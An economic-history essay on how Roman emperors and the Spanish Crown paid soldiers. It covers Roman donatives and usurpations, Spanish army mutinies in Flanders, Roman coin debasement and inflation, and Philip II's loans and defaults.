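A donative was a special cash gift from an emperor to his soldiers, often on taking power. In 41, after officers of the imperial guard killed Caligula, the guard proclaimed his uncle Claudius emperor. Claudius promised each guardsman 3,750 denarii, or 5,000 in another account. The smaller sum was five years' pay. Nero promised the same in 54.

A new emperor who gave the soldiers less than they expected risked losing their loyalty. In 68 a supporter of Galba promised each guardsman 7,500 denarii on his behalf. Galba refused to pay, saying that he chose his soldiers and did not buy them, and the guard killed him a few months later. Pertinax offered 3,000 in 193 and was killed in less than three months. Two senators then bid against each other at the guard's camp, and Didius Julianus won with an offer of 6,250. He lasted about nine weeks, because Severus marched his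 legions from the Danube to Rome and the guard was not strong enough to keep Julianus on the throne.

The recorded gifts to soldiers only loosely fit the usual view that each claimant had to match or beat the last. Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus gave 5,000 denarii by one account and 3,000 by another, Caracalla gave 2,500 and Macrinus promised 5,000, so the amounts fell as well as rose. They also bore no fixed relation to regular pay. But soldiers came to treat the gift as a right, and emperors gave it on more occasions, such as birthdays and the anniversaries of their accession. By the fourth century, according to Speidel, soldiers were receiving more and more of their money as donatives, along with large payments in kind.

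### The emperors of 235 to 284

Most of the emperors who ruled between 235 and 284 were killed by their own soldiers or officers. Herodian, like Dio, blamed the soldiers' greed. Both men belonged to the classes that despised common soldiers and helped to pay for them, and the events that they and later writers describe only partly support their explanation.

Pay seems to have been only one reason soldiers turned against Severus Alexander, who was murdered in 235. The troops on the Rhine thought him stingy and were angry that he wanted to pay the Germans for peace. Maximinus promised them double pay. Herodian also reports that soldiers from the Danube had learned, while fighting Persia under Alexander, that Germans were raiding their home provinces. These men wanted an emperor who would defend their families. Three years later, Maximinus's own soldiers killed him while he was besieging Aquileia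 in northern Italy. He had doubled their pay, but they were hungry, and many had families near Rome, which his enemies held.

In 253 the general Aemilian beat the Goths on the Danube and, according to a late source, promised his men the tribute that the emperor Gallus had been paying the Goths. His troops proclaimed him emperor, and Gallus's soldiers killed Gallus when the two armies met. Aemilian's men had been satisfied with his generosity, but about three months later they killed him because they expected to lose to Valerian, who was approaching with a stronger army. In 269 Postumus, who ruled the separate empire in Gaul, refused to let his soldiers plunder Mainz, a Roman city that had sided with a rival, and they killed him.

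Usurpations were most frequent from the late 240s to the early 270s, rather than soon after the large pay rises of 197, 212 and 235, which suggests that high pay alone did not cause the crisis. No further general rise is on record for those later decades, but Goths, Germans and Persians were attacking several frontiers at once. These invasions created rivals because one emperor could not be on the Rhine, the Danube and the Euphrates at the same time and had to trust generals with large armies. A general who had just won a battle was an obvious candidate for the throne. There were also more candidates than before. *The Impact of the Roman Army* (de Blois and Lo Cascio 2007) points out that army service let provincials rise into the imperial administration. Maximinus himself had started as an ordinary soldier.

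Invasions can't be the whole explanation, because soldiers killed or overthrew four emperors in a row between 217 and 235, before the worst attacks began. The rapid turnover of emperors also raised the cost of the army. More than twenty emperors in 49 years means a new one about every two and a half years. If each gave his troops a donative of half a year's pay on taking power, these payments would have added about a fifth to the wage bill for the same number of soldiers.

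Invasions and civil wars explain the timing of the crisis better than pay does, but pay helps explain why emperors could not get out of it, since each revolt used up money the next emperor needed. Regular pay also stopped protecting emperors. When prices later jumped as the silver coinage failed, a wage fixed in denarii bought little, so soldiers depended on rations and on gifts from whoever was emperor.

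### Unpaid soldiers in the Netherlands

Spain's Army of Flanders, which fought the Dutch rebels from 1567, had many complaints about pay, but its soldiers never tried to put one of their generals on the throne. The king was in Spain, his crown was hereditary, and no general could offer to replace him. Instead, the soldiers mutinied more than 45 times between 1572 and 1607, including at least 21 times after 1596, as Parker (1972) records in *El Ejercito de Flandes y el camino Español 1567-1659*, the Spanish edition of his study of the army. Many mutinies lasted a year or more.

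A Spanish infantryman's basic wage stayed at three escudos a month from 1534 to 1634, while food prices quadrupled. The escudo rose in value, which made up part of the difference. One commander told the king that a careful soldier needed ten placas a day for food alone but earned four. Wages also came late, and in December 1572 the Spanish regiments besieging Haarlem were owed twenty months' pay.

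Soldiers who were owed wages stayed in the army because they had enlisted for the duration of the war and would lose their claim to back pay if they deserted. Parker describes mutiny as their only practical way to collect the money before peace came. Once the first men to refuse orders had won over the rest of their unit, the mutineers expelled the officers and elected a leader, the *electo*, with a small council to advise him. The electo could put a man to death for disobedience. The mutineers shut themselves in a walled town and demanded money from the surrounding villages. In 1594 they demanded it from villages as far as 50 miles away.

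The mutineers' first demand was always all their overdue pay, including what was owed to dead comrades. They then asked for a pardon, passports for anyone who wanted to leave, and the right to move to another company, which let men escape a brutal officer. In 1574 the Spanish veterans also asked for a military hospital, fair food prices and an end to physical punishment without trial.

The government nearly always paid in the end. While it looked for the money, it often granted a *sustento*, a regular allowance and a town to live in, on condition that the mutineers stopped plundering and helped in an emergency. The sums owed were hard to establish. When the men who had occupied Antwerp in 1574 settled, the company registers were seven years old, and the government paid 4,562 men half of what they claimed. In a typical settlement, officials took the coins to a church and counted them into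 each soldier's hat while his creditors waited outside.

The worst violence followed the king's default in September 1575, which wrecked the credit that moved money from Spain to the Netherlands. Foreign troops mutinied in July and August 1576, and many of the other soldiers deserted. The States General, the assembly of the Netherlands provinces, offered to pay the local soldiers itself to win the obedience that the king could no longer afford. On 4 November mutineers from Aalst joined the garrison of Antwerp's citadel and sacked the city, then one of the richest in Europe. Contemporaries put the dead at about 8,000, which may be too high. The soldiers still claimed their wages, and in April 1577 the government paid 1,234,293 florins to 5,334 surviving Spanish veterans, about 231 florins each. They left for Italy with about half a ton of baggage per man.

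*Military Rebellion and Reason of State* (Kattenberg 2016) describes one of the most expensive mutinies. It began at Hamont around Christmas 1599, when General Mendoza's troops were hungry and waiting in the cold for winter quarters. Mendoza wanted to use force but told Archduke Albert, who ruled the Netherlands, that he had no troops he could use, since loyal soldiers might join the mutineers. In March 1600 Albert gave about 3,000 mutineers the town of Diest. With their families and servants they numbered about 6,000, three for every two inhabitants, and they bought their beer tax-free in a town that usually got over half its income from the beer tax.

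That summer the Dutch marched into Flanders, and one of Albert's generals begged the mutineers for help. About 2,000 of them fought for him at Nieuwpoort on 2 July 1600. They were still in mutiny and served in a regiment outside the Spanish general's command. Albert lost the battle, and the mutineers went back to Diest to wait for their money. In 1601 they received 518,000 escudos on top of 27,873 for their upkeep. The total was about 16 percent of what Spain sent the whole army in an average year. The king's council thought the mutineers deserved punishment but advised a full pardon, because "reason of state demands different considerations".

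Every time the government settled with mutineers, other units learned that mutiny got soldiers their wages. In 1594 the government took two months' pay it had promised to an Italian regiment and used it to discharge other Italians who had mutinied. When the regiment found out, it mutinied too. Two Albanian cavalrymen who collected their arrears in February 1599 were in mutiny again by October, after their company had gone unpaid for eight months. An observer in 1605 remarked that mutineers lived comfortably in a large town and were sure of their wages, while loyal soldiers went unpaid and unfed.

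Missing pay does not explain every mutiny, since some units that were owed large sums stayed loyal and others mutinied when they were owed almost nothing. Parker also blames exhaustion. The men who mutinied in April 1574 had spent a winter in the trenches at Haarlem, and they asked not to campaign for more than six months at a stretch. Kattenberg mentions Fernando González de León's later argument that patronage ties between officers and men shaped who rebelled. The whole army never mutinied at once, and Parker thinks its chaotic finances helped prevent this, because some regiments were always better paid than others.

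The government took revenge on mutineers once it needed soldiers less. A ceasefire with the Dutch began in 1607, and on 27 November that year the government paid and pardoned another group of mutineers at Diest. A week later it outlawed them and gave them 24 hours to leave the country. In December 1609, during the truce, it banished everyone who had taken part in three mutinies, including men who had already left the army.

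## The debasement of Roman silver coinage

A Roman emperor who was short of silver could still give his soldiers the number of coins he had promised, because he owned the mint and could make more coins from the same amount of silver. Spain's soldiers in the Netherlands went unpaid when silver failed to reach them. Roman emperors debased the coinage on and off for two hundred years. By about 270 the "silver" coins were nearly all copper, but prices had risen far less than the coins' silver content had fallen. Historians disagree about why prices lagged and why they then jumped.

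### What a mint can gain

For a whole issue of coins, the formula for seigniorage is

seigniorage = N × (F − p × w × f − c)

N is the number of coins and F is the face value of each. Each coin weighs w grams, and f is its fineness, the share of that weight that is silver. The issuer pays p for a gram of silver and c for the copper and labour in one coin.

Suppose an emperor collects 100 million denarii a year in taxes, each containing 2.72 grams of silver, as a good denarius did around AD 100. He melts them down and uses the 272 tonnes of silver to strike 200 million coins of the same weight but half the fineness. Each new coin contains 1.36 grams of silver, which cost him half an old denarius. If copper and labour cost another 0.02 denarii per coin, he gains 0.48 denarii on each, or 96 million in all. For a year he can spend almost twice his income, provided sellers take the new coins at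 the old value.

His gain shrinks as the new coins come back to him in taxes. People who own both kinds keep the old coins and pay their taxes with the new ones, a tendency economists call Gresham's law. Suppose that 60 million of the next year's 100 million arrives in new coins. He can gain only from the 40 million in old coins, which he melts and mints into 80 million, so his gain falls to 40 million, less the cost of minting. Once all taxes are paid in new coins, he gains nothing and his income is back to 100 million.

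By then sellers may have doubled their prices, so 100 million coins buy half as much and the ruler is worse off than when he started. If he halves the fineness again, he gets 200 million coins, which buy only what 100 million bought before he began. He could avoid this by raising taxes as fast as prices rise, if taxpayers accept it. Silver from his own mines also helps, because it has never been coined and each gram now makes twice as many coins as before. But that advantage also lasts only until prices rise, so debasement pays best where prices rise slowly.

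### From Nero to Gallienus

Under Augustus a Roman pound of silver, about 322 grams, made 84 denarii. In 64 Nero cut the coin's weight to 1/96 of a pound and its silver content to 80 percent, so a pound of silver made 120. His successors struck some denarii at 80 percent silver and others at about 90, until Trajan settled on 80 in the year 100, according to Haklai-Rotenberg's *Aurelian’s Monetary Reform* (2011). Silver content fell to 70 percent in 155, according to *Coinage and the Roman Economy in the Antonine Period* by Howgego, Butcher and colleagues. The coin also became lighter in the 180s, and its silver content fell to about 50 percent early in the reign of Septimius Severus, who took power in 193.

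| From | Coin | Weight (grams) | Fineness | Silver behind each denarius of face value (grams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustus | denarius | 3.8 | nearly pure | 3.8 |
| 64 | denarius | 3.4 | 80% | 2.7 |
| 155 | denarius | 3.4 | 70% | 2.4 |
| 180 | denarius | 3.2 | 67% | 2.1 |
| 187 | denarius | 2.8 | 67% | 1.9 |
| about 194 | denarius | about 3 | about 50% | about 1.5 |
| 215 | antoninianus | about 4.5 | about 50% | about 1.1 |
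| late 260s | antoninianus | about 3.5 | 2–3% | about 0.04 |
| 274 | reformed antoninianus | 4.0 | 5% | 0.1 |

The last column is weight multiplied by fineness, halved for the antoninianus. Caracalla introduced this larger silver coin in 215, with a portrait of the emperor in a crown of rays. Nobody knows its ancient name. It weighed as much as one and a half denarii, and most historians think it passed for two. If so, Caracalla cut the silver per denarius of face value by a quarter without changing the fineness.

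No ancient writer gives the coin's value, however. *Debasement and the decline of Rome*, Butcher's history of modern opinions on the subject, cites earlier scholars who valued it at one and a quarter denarii and others at one and a half. At one and a half it would not have been a debasement. The historian A. H. M. Jones argued in the 1950s that it must have been worth two, because the emperor would otherwise have had no reason to issue it. His argument assumes that emperors changed their coins only to save silver, which is the point in dispute. The later history of the coinage is better evidence. Emperors dropped the antoninianus for a time and revived it in 238, and after about 240 their mints hardly struck denarii. If the larger coin passed for two, the mints had good reason to prefer it, since it was the cheaper way to make a payment.

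The silver in an antoninianus then fell from about 2.2 grams in 238 to less than 0.1 grams thirty years later, according to Estiot (2004), as summarised in *Monetary system*. It fell fastest after 253, when invasions and usurpers had cut the empire's tax income, and was lowest under Gallienus and Claudius II (268–270). Emperors also struck many more coins. Production of imperial coins expanded from two mints with nine workshops in 238 to seven mints with 33 workshops by 270.

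The debasement of the silver antoninianus also damaged the other coins. A sestertius, a large brass coin, was officially worth an eighth of an antoninianus, but by the 260s it contained more metal than one. Mints in the west stopped regularly striking bronze in 262, and the mint in Italy melted old sestertii to make antoniniani. Gold coins varied so much in weight under Gallienus that people may have had to weigh them.

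With the fineness at 2 or 3 percent, p × w × f was already close to zero, so emperors could save almost nothing by debasing the coins further. They could gain more only by striking more coins or giving each coin a higher face value.

### Looking inside a coin

For about twenty years most historians took their figures for silver content from D. R. Walker, who measured thousands of coins in the 1970s by X-ray fluorescence. This method identifies metals by the radiation they give off when struck by X-rays. It does not harm the coin, but it measures only a thin surface layer, which in Roman silver coins contains more silver than the inside. Roman mints enriched the surface at the expense of the core, so new coins looked better than they were. Over centuries in the ground, copper near the surface then corroded away, leaving the outside even richer in silver.

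Kevin Butcher and Matthew Ponting sampled the metal inside the coins, as L. H. Cope had done for some issues in the 1960s and 1970s. Their work and more careful dating changed the account of how the debasement proceeded. A typical handbook of the 1890s had the share of copper rising gradually, from 15–18 percent under Trajan to 20 under Hadrian, 25 under Marcus Aurelius and 30 under Commodus. On the newer figures, from Howgego and colleagues, the denarius held at 80 percent silver from AD 100 to 155 and then dropped in steps. Those figures rest partly on analyses that Butcher and Ponting had not yet published, and later results may revise the steps again.

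Walker thought that Trajan debased the denarius in 107, after his expensive wars in Dacia. The debasement is now dated to 100, before the first campaign, so Trajan seems to have been saving silver for a war he was planning. The debasement of 155 happened under Antoninus Pius, whose reign historians usually regard as peaceful. Debasements still tend to coincide with heavy spending, but less neatly than in Walker's account.

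Elio Lo Cascio has proposed another motive. Gold, silver and bronze coins exchanged at fixed rates, so if the price of silver bullion rose enough, the denarius would be worth more as metal than as money. An emperor might then reduce its silver just to maintain those rates. This explanation fits the decline of several large mines from the 160s onwards and the fact that fineness sometimes rose again after a debasement. But no series of bullion prices survives to test it, and it can hardly account for a coin with 2 percent silver.

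### Prices in Egypt

Kallmes (2018), in *Imperial Monetary Policy and Social Reaction in Third Century Rome*, estimates that the silver in a denarius, or its equivalent, fell from 2.7 grams to 0.04 between 160 and 274, while the coinage lost only 50 to 70 percent of its purchasing power, which means that prices doubled or roughly tripled. If people had valued coins only for their silver, prices would have risen 67-fold, or 60-fold if the denarius of 160 held 2.4 grams, as the newer dating implies. Between 274 and 301 the coinage lost at least another 90 percent of its purchasing power, even though Aurelian had just put more silver into it.

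The only long series of prices comes from papyri found in Egypt. In the 1990s, Dominic Rathbone collected prices of wheat, wine and donkeys and concluded that they were stable from the later first century to the 160s, doubled by about 190, and were stable again until around 274, when they jumped tenfold or more. Most historians accepted this account. Kelly (2021), in *Third-Century Price Inflation Reassessed*, tested it with more goods and a statistical method.

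Kelly searched nearly 19,000 documents for the prices of wheat, barley, wine and donkeys. He added eight series that should roughly follow prices, including rents, wages, the size of loans and the price of slaves. He dropped any document he could not date to within 25 years either way, and used the median when a document gave several prices for the same year. He then fitted each series with a smooth curve that can bend twice, because in Rathbone's account the price curve up to 270 has two bends, one where prices start rising and another where they level off. Kelly stopped at 270 so that the great leap would not distort the curves.

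Wheat prices rose by only 0.1 percent a year from 190 to 270, consistent with Rathbone's account. Barley rose by 1.4 percent a year, wine by 0.7 and donkeys by 1.5. Kelly averaged the four, giving more weight to goods with more observations, and got 1.1 percent a year, which multiplies prices by about 2.4 over eighty years. Daily wages rose at the same rate, so a labourer's pay kept up with prices in general and bought much more wheat.

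Kelly thinks wheat was different because the state intervened in its market. Officials collected taxes and rents in wheat and also bought it, usually at eight drachmas an artaba (roughly 40 litres). Around AD 200, private buyers were paying 10 to 20 drachmas, so the state was in effect taxing farmers when it bought at eight. Sellers of wine and barley haggled over obols, which were fractions of a drachma, but the price of wheat moved in round steps of four drachmas, which suggests custom more than bargaining. The customary price could still change, and in 246 the governor of Egypt ordered people around the city of Oxyrhynchus to declare their private stocks, which the state might buy at 24 drachmas.

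These results depend on few observations. For the years after 190, Kelly had 27 documents for private wheat sales, 40 for wine, 14 for donkeys and 10 for barley, and donkey prices also vary with the animal's age and health. When he used baskets of goods based on what people might have consumed, the estimated rate fell to 0.9 or 0.7 percent. He did not claim he could calculate the probability that prices rose. Eleven of his twelve series rose after 190, but they are not all independent evidence, since rents and wages follow prices.

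Fitting a smooth curve to prices can also make one sudden jump look like gradual inflation. But Kelly got similar rates by fitting straight lines to only the data after 190, which the doubling of prices in the later second century could not have affected. Slow inflation in most goods therefore seems more likely than none. At Kelly's rate, prices rose by a little under half between 200 and 235, while soldiers' pay tripled.

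Whether prices stayed level or multiplied by 2.4, they rose far less than the silver content of the coins fell. Egypt's separate coinage, however, makes it hard to test there whether debasement raised prices. The Egyptian tetradrachm, a four-drachma piece, was officially worth one denarius but was mostly copper, with 12 to 20 percent silver from Nero's reign to Hadrian's. People arriving in Egypt had to exchange their silver coins for local ones. The tetradrachm's silver content did not rise and fall with that of imperial coins, so an Egyptian farmer who raised his prices was not necessarily reacting to changes at the mint in Rome. The official rate linked the two coinages, but nobody knows how well it held in private exchanges outside Egypt. No comparable prices survive from Gaul, Italy or Syria.

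### Metal, quantity and trust

Prices lagged the debasement by decades, so the coins' value cannot have depended only on their silver unless people took decades to notice the change. Haklai-Rotenberg doubts that they could have been so naive. People who buried savings in the third century preferred older and better coins, so they could tell which coins had more silver. Silver content seems to have mattered much more to people saving coins for years than to people who meant to spend them soon. Kallmes draws a similar distinction and argues that the silver coinage had become in some respects fiat money, meaning money that people accept on the ruler's word.

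A rival explanation looks at the number of coins. Economists write it as

M × V = P × Q

where M is the amount of money, V the number of times a year that each unit changes hands, P the price level and Q the volume of goods that people buy with money. If M doubles and V and Q stay the same, P doubles. The increase from nine mint workshops to 33 looks like a large rise in M, but prices rose slowly during it. Part of the answer may be that M grew less than the number of antoniniani, since those coins were replacing gold, denarii and brass that people had hoarded or melted. Q may have grown too, if more people were using coins for everyday purchases. Butcher points out that historians often combine the metal explanation with the quantity explanation without noticing that they imply different ideas of what money is. If a coin is worth its metal, then making more of them should not by itself make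 each one worth less.

A fiduciary coin is one that people accept for more than its metal is worth because they expect others to accept it from them. Acceptance by the tax collector matters most, because taxes are due every year. In 260, when bankers in Oxyrhynchus closed their doors to avoid taking new coins, the local governor ordered them to reopen and accept everything except forgeries. His order mentions earlier refusals. But these coins contained no less silver than the ones before them, and they bore the names of Macrianus and Quietus, two young usurpers who were dead within about a year. The bankers may have refused the coins because they doubted the usurpers would last.

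Some historians blame such disasters for the loss of trust in the coinage. The dates again don't fit well, because Egyptian prices did not jump until about fourteen years after the worst humiliation, the Persian capture of the emperor Valerian in 260.

### Aurelian's reform of 274

Aurelian took power in 270. In 271 the mint workers in Rome, who had apparently been keeping some of the silver meant for the coins, revolted. An ancient historian put the dead at 7,000. In 274, after retaking the breakaway governments in Gaul and the east, Aurelian issued a better antoninianus with about 5 percent silver and a thin silver wash. Most of the new coins carried the mark XXI or its equivalent in Greek numerals. Scholars have argued for a century over its meaning. The most likely reading is twenty parts of copper to one of silver, because some slightly later coins marked XI contain about 10 percent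 silver.

Haklai-Rotenberg argues that this reform, which improved the coin, destroyed people's trust in it. She gives each coin three values. The metallic value is what its metal would fetch, the official value is what the government declares, and the exchange value is what the coin buys. The exchange value can't stay below the metallic value, because owners would melt the coin. In her view it did not exceed the official value either, since a government gains nothing by declaring a coin worth less than people will give for it. Trust decides where between these limits the exchange value falls. She leaves the exact relation open, but the simplest formula that fits is

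exchange value = metallic value + trust × (official value − metallic value)

with trust running from 0 to 1. Take a coin with an official value of 2 denarii and metal worth 0.1. With complete trust it buys 2 denarii worth of goods, and with none it buys 0.1, so that prices rise twentyfold. The metal could lose nearly all its value beforehand without affecting prices, as long as trust stayed close to 1.

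She thinks trust stayed high because for some two and a half centuries the government had taken coins back at the value at which it issued them. In 274, she argues, Aurelian raised the official value of all silver coins, old and new. People then expected further changes whenever it suited an emperor, so they stopped believing in official values, and prices moved towards what the metal was worth.

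No ancient source states that Aurelian raised the coin's value. The only account of the reform is by Zosimus, a historian who wrote more than two hundred years later. He says the emperor distributed a new silver coin and had people hand in the counterfeit one, which ended confusion in their dealings. Haklai-Rotenberg infers the higher value from the treasury's interests, since a coin with more silver cost more to make and Aurelian would have wanted something in return.

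Estiot reads the same sentence the other way. In her reconstruction, the new coin was worth two denarii, as the antoninianus had been, the old coins fell to one denarius each, and Aurelian recalled them at two old coins for one new. Two old coins with 2 to 3 percent silver contained about as much silver as one new coin with 5 percent, so the government would have gained mainly some copper, although the summary of her work calls the exchange lucrative. Hoards partly support her reconstruction. In Italy and the Balkans the old coins disappear from hoards within a few years, which suggests that the recall succeeded there, while in Gaul people went on using them and the new coins were rare.

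In both readings the government changed the value of coins that people already owned, so the argument about trust is compatible with either. But trust cannot be measured, and Haklai-Rotenberg infers its collapse from the same price rise that the collapse is supposed to explain. Raising a coin's official value also raises prices in denarii without any loss of trust. If a coin counts as 2 denarii one day and 5 the next, a jar of wine that costs one coin goes from 2 denarii to 5. This may account for part of the price rise.

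The jump also appears in Egyptian prices. Aurelian had reformed the Egyptian tetradrachm in the autumn of 273, and according to Estiot he cut its weight by 15 percent, far too little to explain a tenfold rise. The timing is still the best evidence linking the rise to the reform, because the older explanations do not account for why prices jumped in the mid-270s and not ten years earlier. The coin's low silver content and a loss of trust probably both contributed. A coin that was half silver could have survived a clumsy reform, since its owners would still have had the silver.

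### Memories of 1923

Butcher argues that the runaway inflation popular histories often describe in the third century owes much to the experience of modern Europe. Edward Gibbon hardly mentions debasement in his history of Rome's decline (1776–1789). The German historian Theodor Mommsen shaped the inflation story in 1860, when he called the antoninianus a double denarius and the paper money of its day. His French translator compared it with the assignats, the notes that the French revolutionaries had printed until they were worthless. Over the next sixty years, many scholars paid little attention to Mommsen's view or valued the coin at one and a half denarii.

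In 1923 Harold Mattingly of the British Museum endorsed the view that the antoninianus was worth one and a half denarii. The German mark then collapsed, and in 1927 he wrote that there could be little doubt the coin was worth two. He also described the third century as a state bankruptcy like the one from which Germany had just emerged. His view became standard, and a German handbook of 1938 compared the 7,000 dead of the mint revolt under Aurelian with the 20,000 people who had been printing banknotes in 1923.

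Butcher infers the influence from the dates and the language, since Mattingly did not explain his change of mind. The belief could be true whatever its origin. The coins of Claudius II are almost pure copper, and papyri provide independent evidence of the leap in Egyptian prices. But the German inflation was far greater. Between 15 October and 20 November 1923 the mark lost 99.9 percent of its value against the pound. A tenfold price rise spread evenly between 274 and 301 would be about 9 percent a year, although in Egypt much of it seems to have come at once. Nobody has found evidence of inflation on that scale between 215 and 270, when the debasement was at its worst.

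Butcher takes no position on what the antoninianus was worth. He asks whether a copper coin backed by the state's credit could have worked, as the mark's replacement did in Germany. Egyptian prices before 274 suggest that such a coin did work for a while.

### Grain, price limits and gold

The treasury lost heavily when prices leapt, because the revenue from a tax fixed in denarii then bought about a tenth of what it had before. A tax in wheat kept its value, because a sack of wheat feeds the same number of soldiers whatever the denarius is worth. Emperors relied more and more on taxes in kind, and Jones and others thought that the failure of the coinage had forced them to. Kallmes adds that an emperor who demanded goods was refusing to accept his own coins at face value, which gave his subjects another reason to distrust the coins. Egyptian farmers had always paid much of their tax in wheat,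 so the change was one of degree. An emperor also gives up seigniorage on whatever he collects and spends in kind.

Diocletian also tried to repair the coinage. In 294 he issued the *argenteus*, a silver coin of good quality at 96 to the pound, and the *nummus*, a large copper coin with about 4 percent silver. People immediately hoarded both. They may have hoarded the argenteus because its silver was worth more than its face value of 50 denarii. If silver already cost the 6,000 denarii a pound that Diocletian allowed in 301, each coin contained about 62 denarii of silver.

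In September 301 Diocletian doubled the face value of the coins without altering them, making the argenteus worth 100 denarii and the nummus 25. This was pure seigniorage, since he could now turn a pound of silver into coins worth 9,600 denarii. The doubling also gave sellers a reason to raise their prices. Later that year he issued the Edict on Maximum Prices, which capped the prices of food and goods, as well as wages, across the empire, but it failed. Haklai-Rotenberg thinks the inflation he was fighting had started with his reform of 294.

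Diocletian's price edict of 301 set gold at 72,000 denarii a pound. Under Caracalla, a pound of gold had made 50 coins officially worth 25 denarii each, or 1,250 denarii in all. Gold had become 58 times as expensive, so the denarius had lost about 98 percent of its value in gold. The coinage had already lost about the same share of its silver by 270. People did end up valuing the denarius roughly as its metal content would predict, but about a generation after the silver was removed.

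The edict gave the same price for gold in coins and gold in bars, so a gold coin was a convenient piece of gold. Constantine based his currency on this principle, striking the solidus, a gold coin, at 72 to the pound, and his successors kept it stable for centuries. A coin that circulates at the value of its metal earns its issuer almost no seigniorage, so an emperor who needed more solidi had to find more gold. But later governments kept raising the face value of their copper coins, and Jones thought that inflation was worse in the fourth century than in the third.

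## Spanish borrowing, defaults and copper money

Philip II never debased his silver coins. His bankers paid his bills in Antwerp, Genoa and Milan, where merchants valued a Castilian coin by its silver, so debased coins would have bought no more there. When his wars cost more than his taxes brought in, he borrowed, and four times he stopped paying his bankers. Drelichman and Voth reconstructed his accounts and concluded that he was short of cash but able to pay in the end, whereas historians had long treated the defaults as proof that Spain was ruined at the height of its power. The accounts cover only his reign. His son and grandson defaulted more often and issued huge amounts of copper money.

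### Bonds, loans and the Cortes

Most of the Crown's debt consisted of juros, long-term bonds that paid interest from a specific tax, such as the sales taxes of Seville. Most juros had no repayment date. They paid 5 to 7 percent a year, and an owner could sell them after paying the Crown a fee. Nobles, merchants and foreign investors trusted the safest ones because cities, not royal officials, collected the taxes behind them, as Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley explain in *Debt policy under constraints* (2014). Each city paid bondholders their interest first and sent the king the rest.

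Philip II never stopped paying juros, but an owner could lose money if the tax that funded his bond yielded too little. A revolt in Granada between 1568 and 1571 destroyed many of the mulberry trees that fed the region's silkworms. Bonds funded by the local silk tax soon sold for 40 to 50 percent below face value.

The king could sell juros only against taxes that the Cortes had classed as "ordinary". Much of this income was the *encabezamiento*, a fixed sum that the cities agreed to pay for about six years at a time. The amount of juros he could sell therefore had a limit of roughly

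ceiling on juros = ordinary revenue / interest rate

Ordinary revenue of 3 million ducats could cover 7 percent interest on at most about 43 million ducats of debt. To borrow more, the king had to persuade the cities to pay more tax. By 1573 interest on juros cost about 2.75 million ducats a year, more than half of what the Crown collected.

The king raised money quickly through asientos, short-term loans from bankers that usually lasted about two years. Drelichman and Voth, in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, examined 438 asientos from 1566 to 1600. Bankers delivered 62 percent of the money outside Castile, more than half of that in Flanders, and the king repaid them in Castile. The law capped interest at 10 percent, but bankers also earned money through exchange rates, delivery fees and licences to export silver, which brought their median return to about 14 percent.

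The king repaid many asientos from his tax on American silver. The Cortes had no control over this tax, but the king could not normally sell juros against it. It provided 40 percent of his revenue in some years and almost nothing in others. Bankers therefore agreed in many contracts to accept lower interest or later repayment if, for example, the fleet was late. Drelichman and Voth found at least one such clause in 270 of the 393 contracts they studied in *Risk Sharing with the Monarch* (2013).

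Bankers from Genoa made about two thirds of these loans. They often took juros as security, which let the king turn short-term debt into long-term debt. A Genoese banker might pay 100,000 ducats to the army in Flanders and receive juros with the same face value. If the silver arrives, the king repays him and he returns the juros. If it doesn't, he sells them to savers in Burgos or Seville, and the king owes the savers interest. Once the king reached the ceiling on juros, he had no more good ones to offer, and bankers who lent to him had only his promise to repay.

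### The four defaults of Philip II

| Year | Circumstances | Short-term debt affected | Settlement | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1557 | Debts from Charles V's wars; war with France | Mainly loans from German bankers | Negotiations continued past the 1560 default | No reliable figure |
| 1560 | Low silver receipts in the preceding years | Mainly loans from German bankers | Bankers took over Crown land and monopolies | No reliable figure |
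| 1575 | Wars against the Dutch and the Ottomans; juros near their ceiling | 14.6 million ducats, about two years' revenue | Low-interest juros, agreed in 1577 | About 62% |
| 1596 | No silver fleet in 1594; war with England | 7 million ducats, about 65% of a year's revenue | Juros, mostly at 5%, agreed in 1597 | About 80% |

Philip stopped paying his creditors in 1557, a year after he became king. His father, Charles V, had borrowed heavily from the Fugger and Welser families of Augsburg. The Fuggers eventually received the right to run royal assets, including the mercury mines at Almadén. Nobody can say what share of the debt this repaid, because the mines and lands are hard to value. Negotiations lasted until 1566.

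The default of 1 September 1575 followed a peak in military spending in 1574. Bankers held juros, or royal bonds, as security for about 9.8 million of the 14.6 million ducats they were owed. Of that 9.8 million, 4.3 million was secured by bonds on the income of the Casa de la Contratación, the Seville office that taxed American silver, and these bonds had lost up to half their value. Under the settlement, bankers who held bonds as security recovered almost 80 percent of their capital, while those without lost more than half. The bankers also agreed to lend the king another 5 million ducats.

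Philip recognised the full face value of his debts, so the bankers' losses came from the low interest on the new bonds. A perpetual bond with a face value of 100 that pays 4 a year is worth only about 57 to an investor who can earn 7 percent elsewhere. Drelichman and Voth used this method to estimate that the settlement was worth, on average, 62 percent of what the bankers had originally been promised. Some bankers received compensation in later contracts, so the true share may be higher.

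The default of 1596 was milder. The silver that arrived in 1595 had not made up for the missing fleet of 1594, and the king was paying to defend Spain against England and France. The settlement took only a year and turned two thirds of the debt into 5 percent juros. The Crown repaid the rest in full through an exchange of juros.

### Rebuilding the king's accounts

Philip had only a vague idea of his finances, and later historians had to rely on figures for scattered years. Drelichman and Voth read every clause of all 416 asientos from 1566 to 1596. Earlier historians had used the sums on the front pages, which included transfers and currency exchange that added nothing to the king's debt. The loans averaged 80 percent of those sums. The standard earlier series also counted some loans twice, because commanders borrowed in the field and officials in Madrid then wrote new contracts for the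 same money.

Drelichman and Voth calculated the cost of each loan from its schedule of payments. They estimated the interest on juros by filling in the gaps between the few years with records, and compiled military spending from studies of individual campaigns. They also had figures for total debt in 1565, 1575 and 1596. They calculated the remaining item, non-military spending, as whatever made the budget balance, so it includes any error in the other figures. Non-military spending came to 18.7 million ducats over the whole period, against 146.2 million for the military.

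| Yearly averages | 1566–1574 | 1575–1584 | 1585–1596 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million ducats) | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Military spending (million ducats) | 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Other spending (million ducats) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Debt service (million ducats) | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Budget balance (million ducats) | −1.9 | +0.8 | −2.7 |
| Military spending as share of revenue | 66% | 39% | 72% |
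| Debt as multiple of revenue | 5.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Sustainable multiple | 3.6 | 7.5 | 3.7 |

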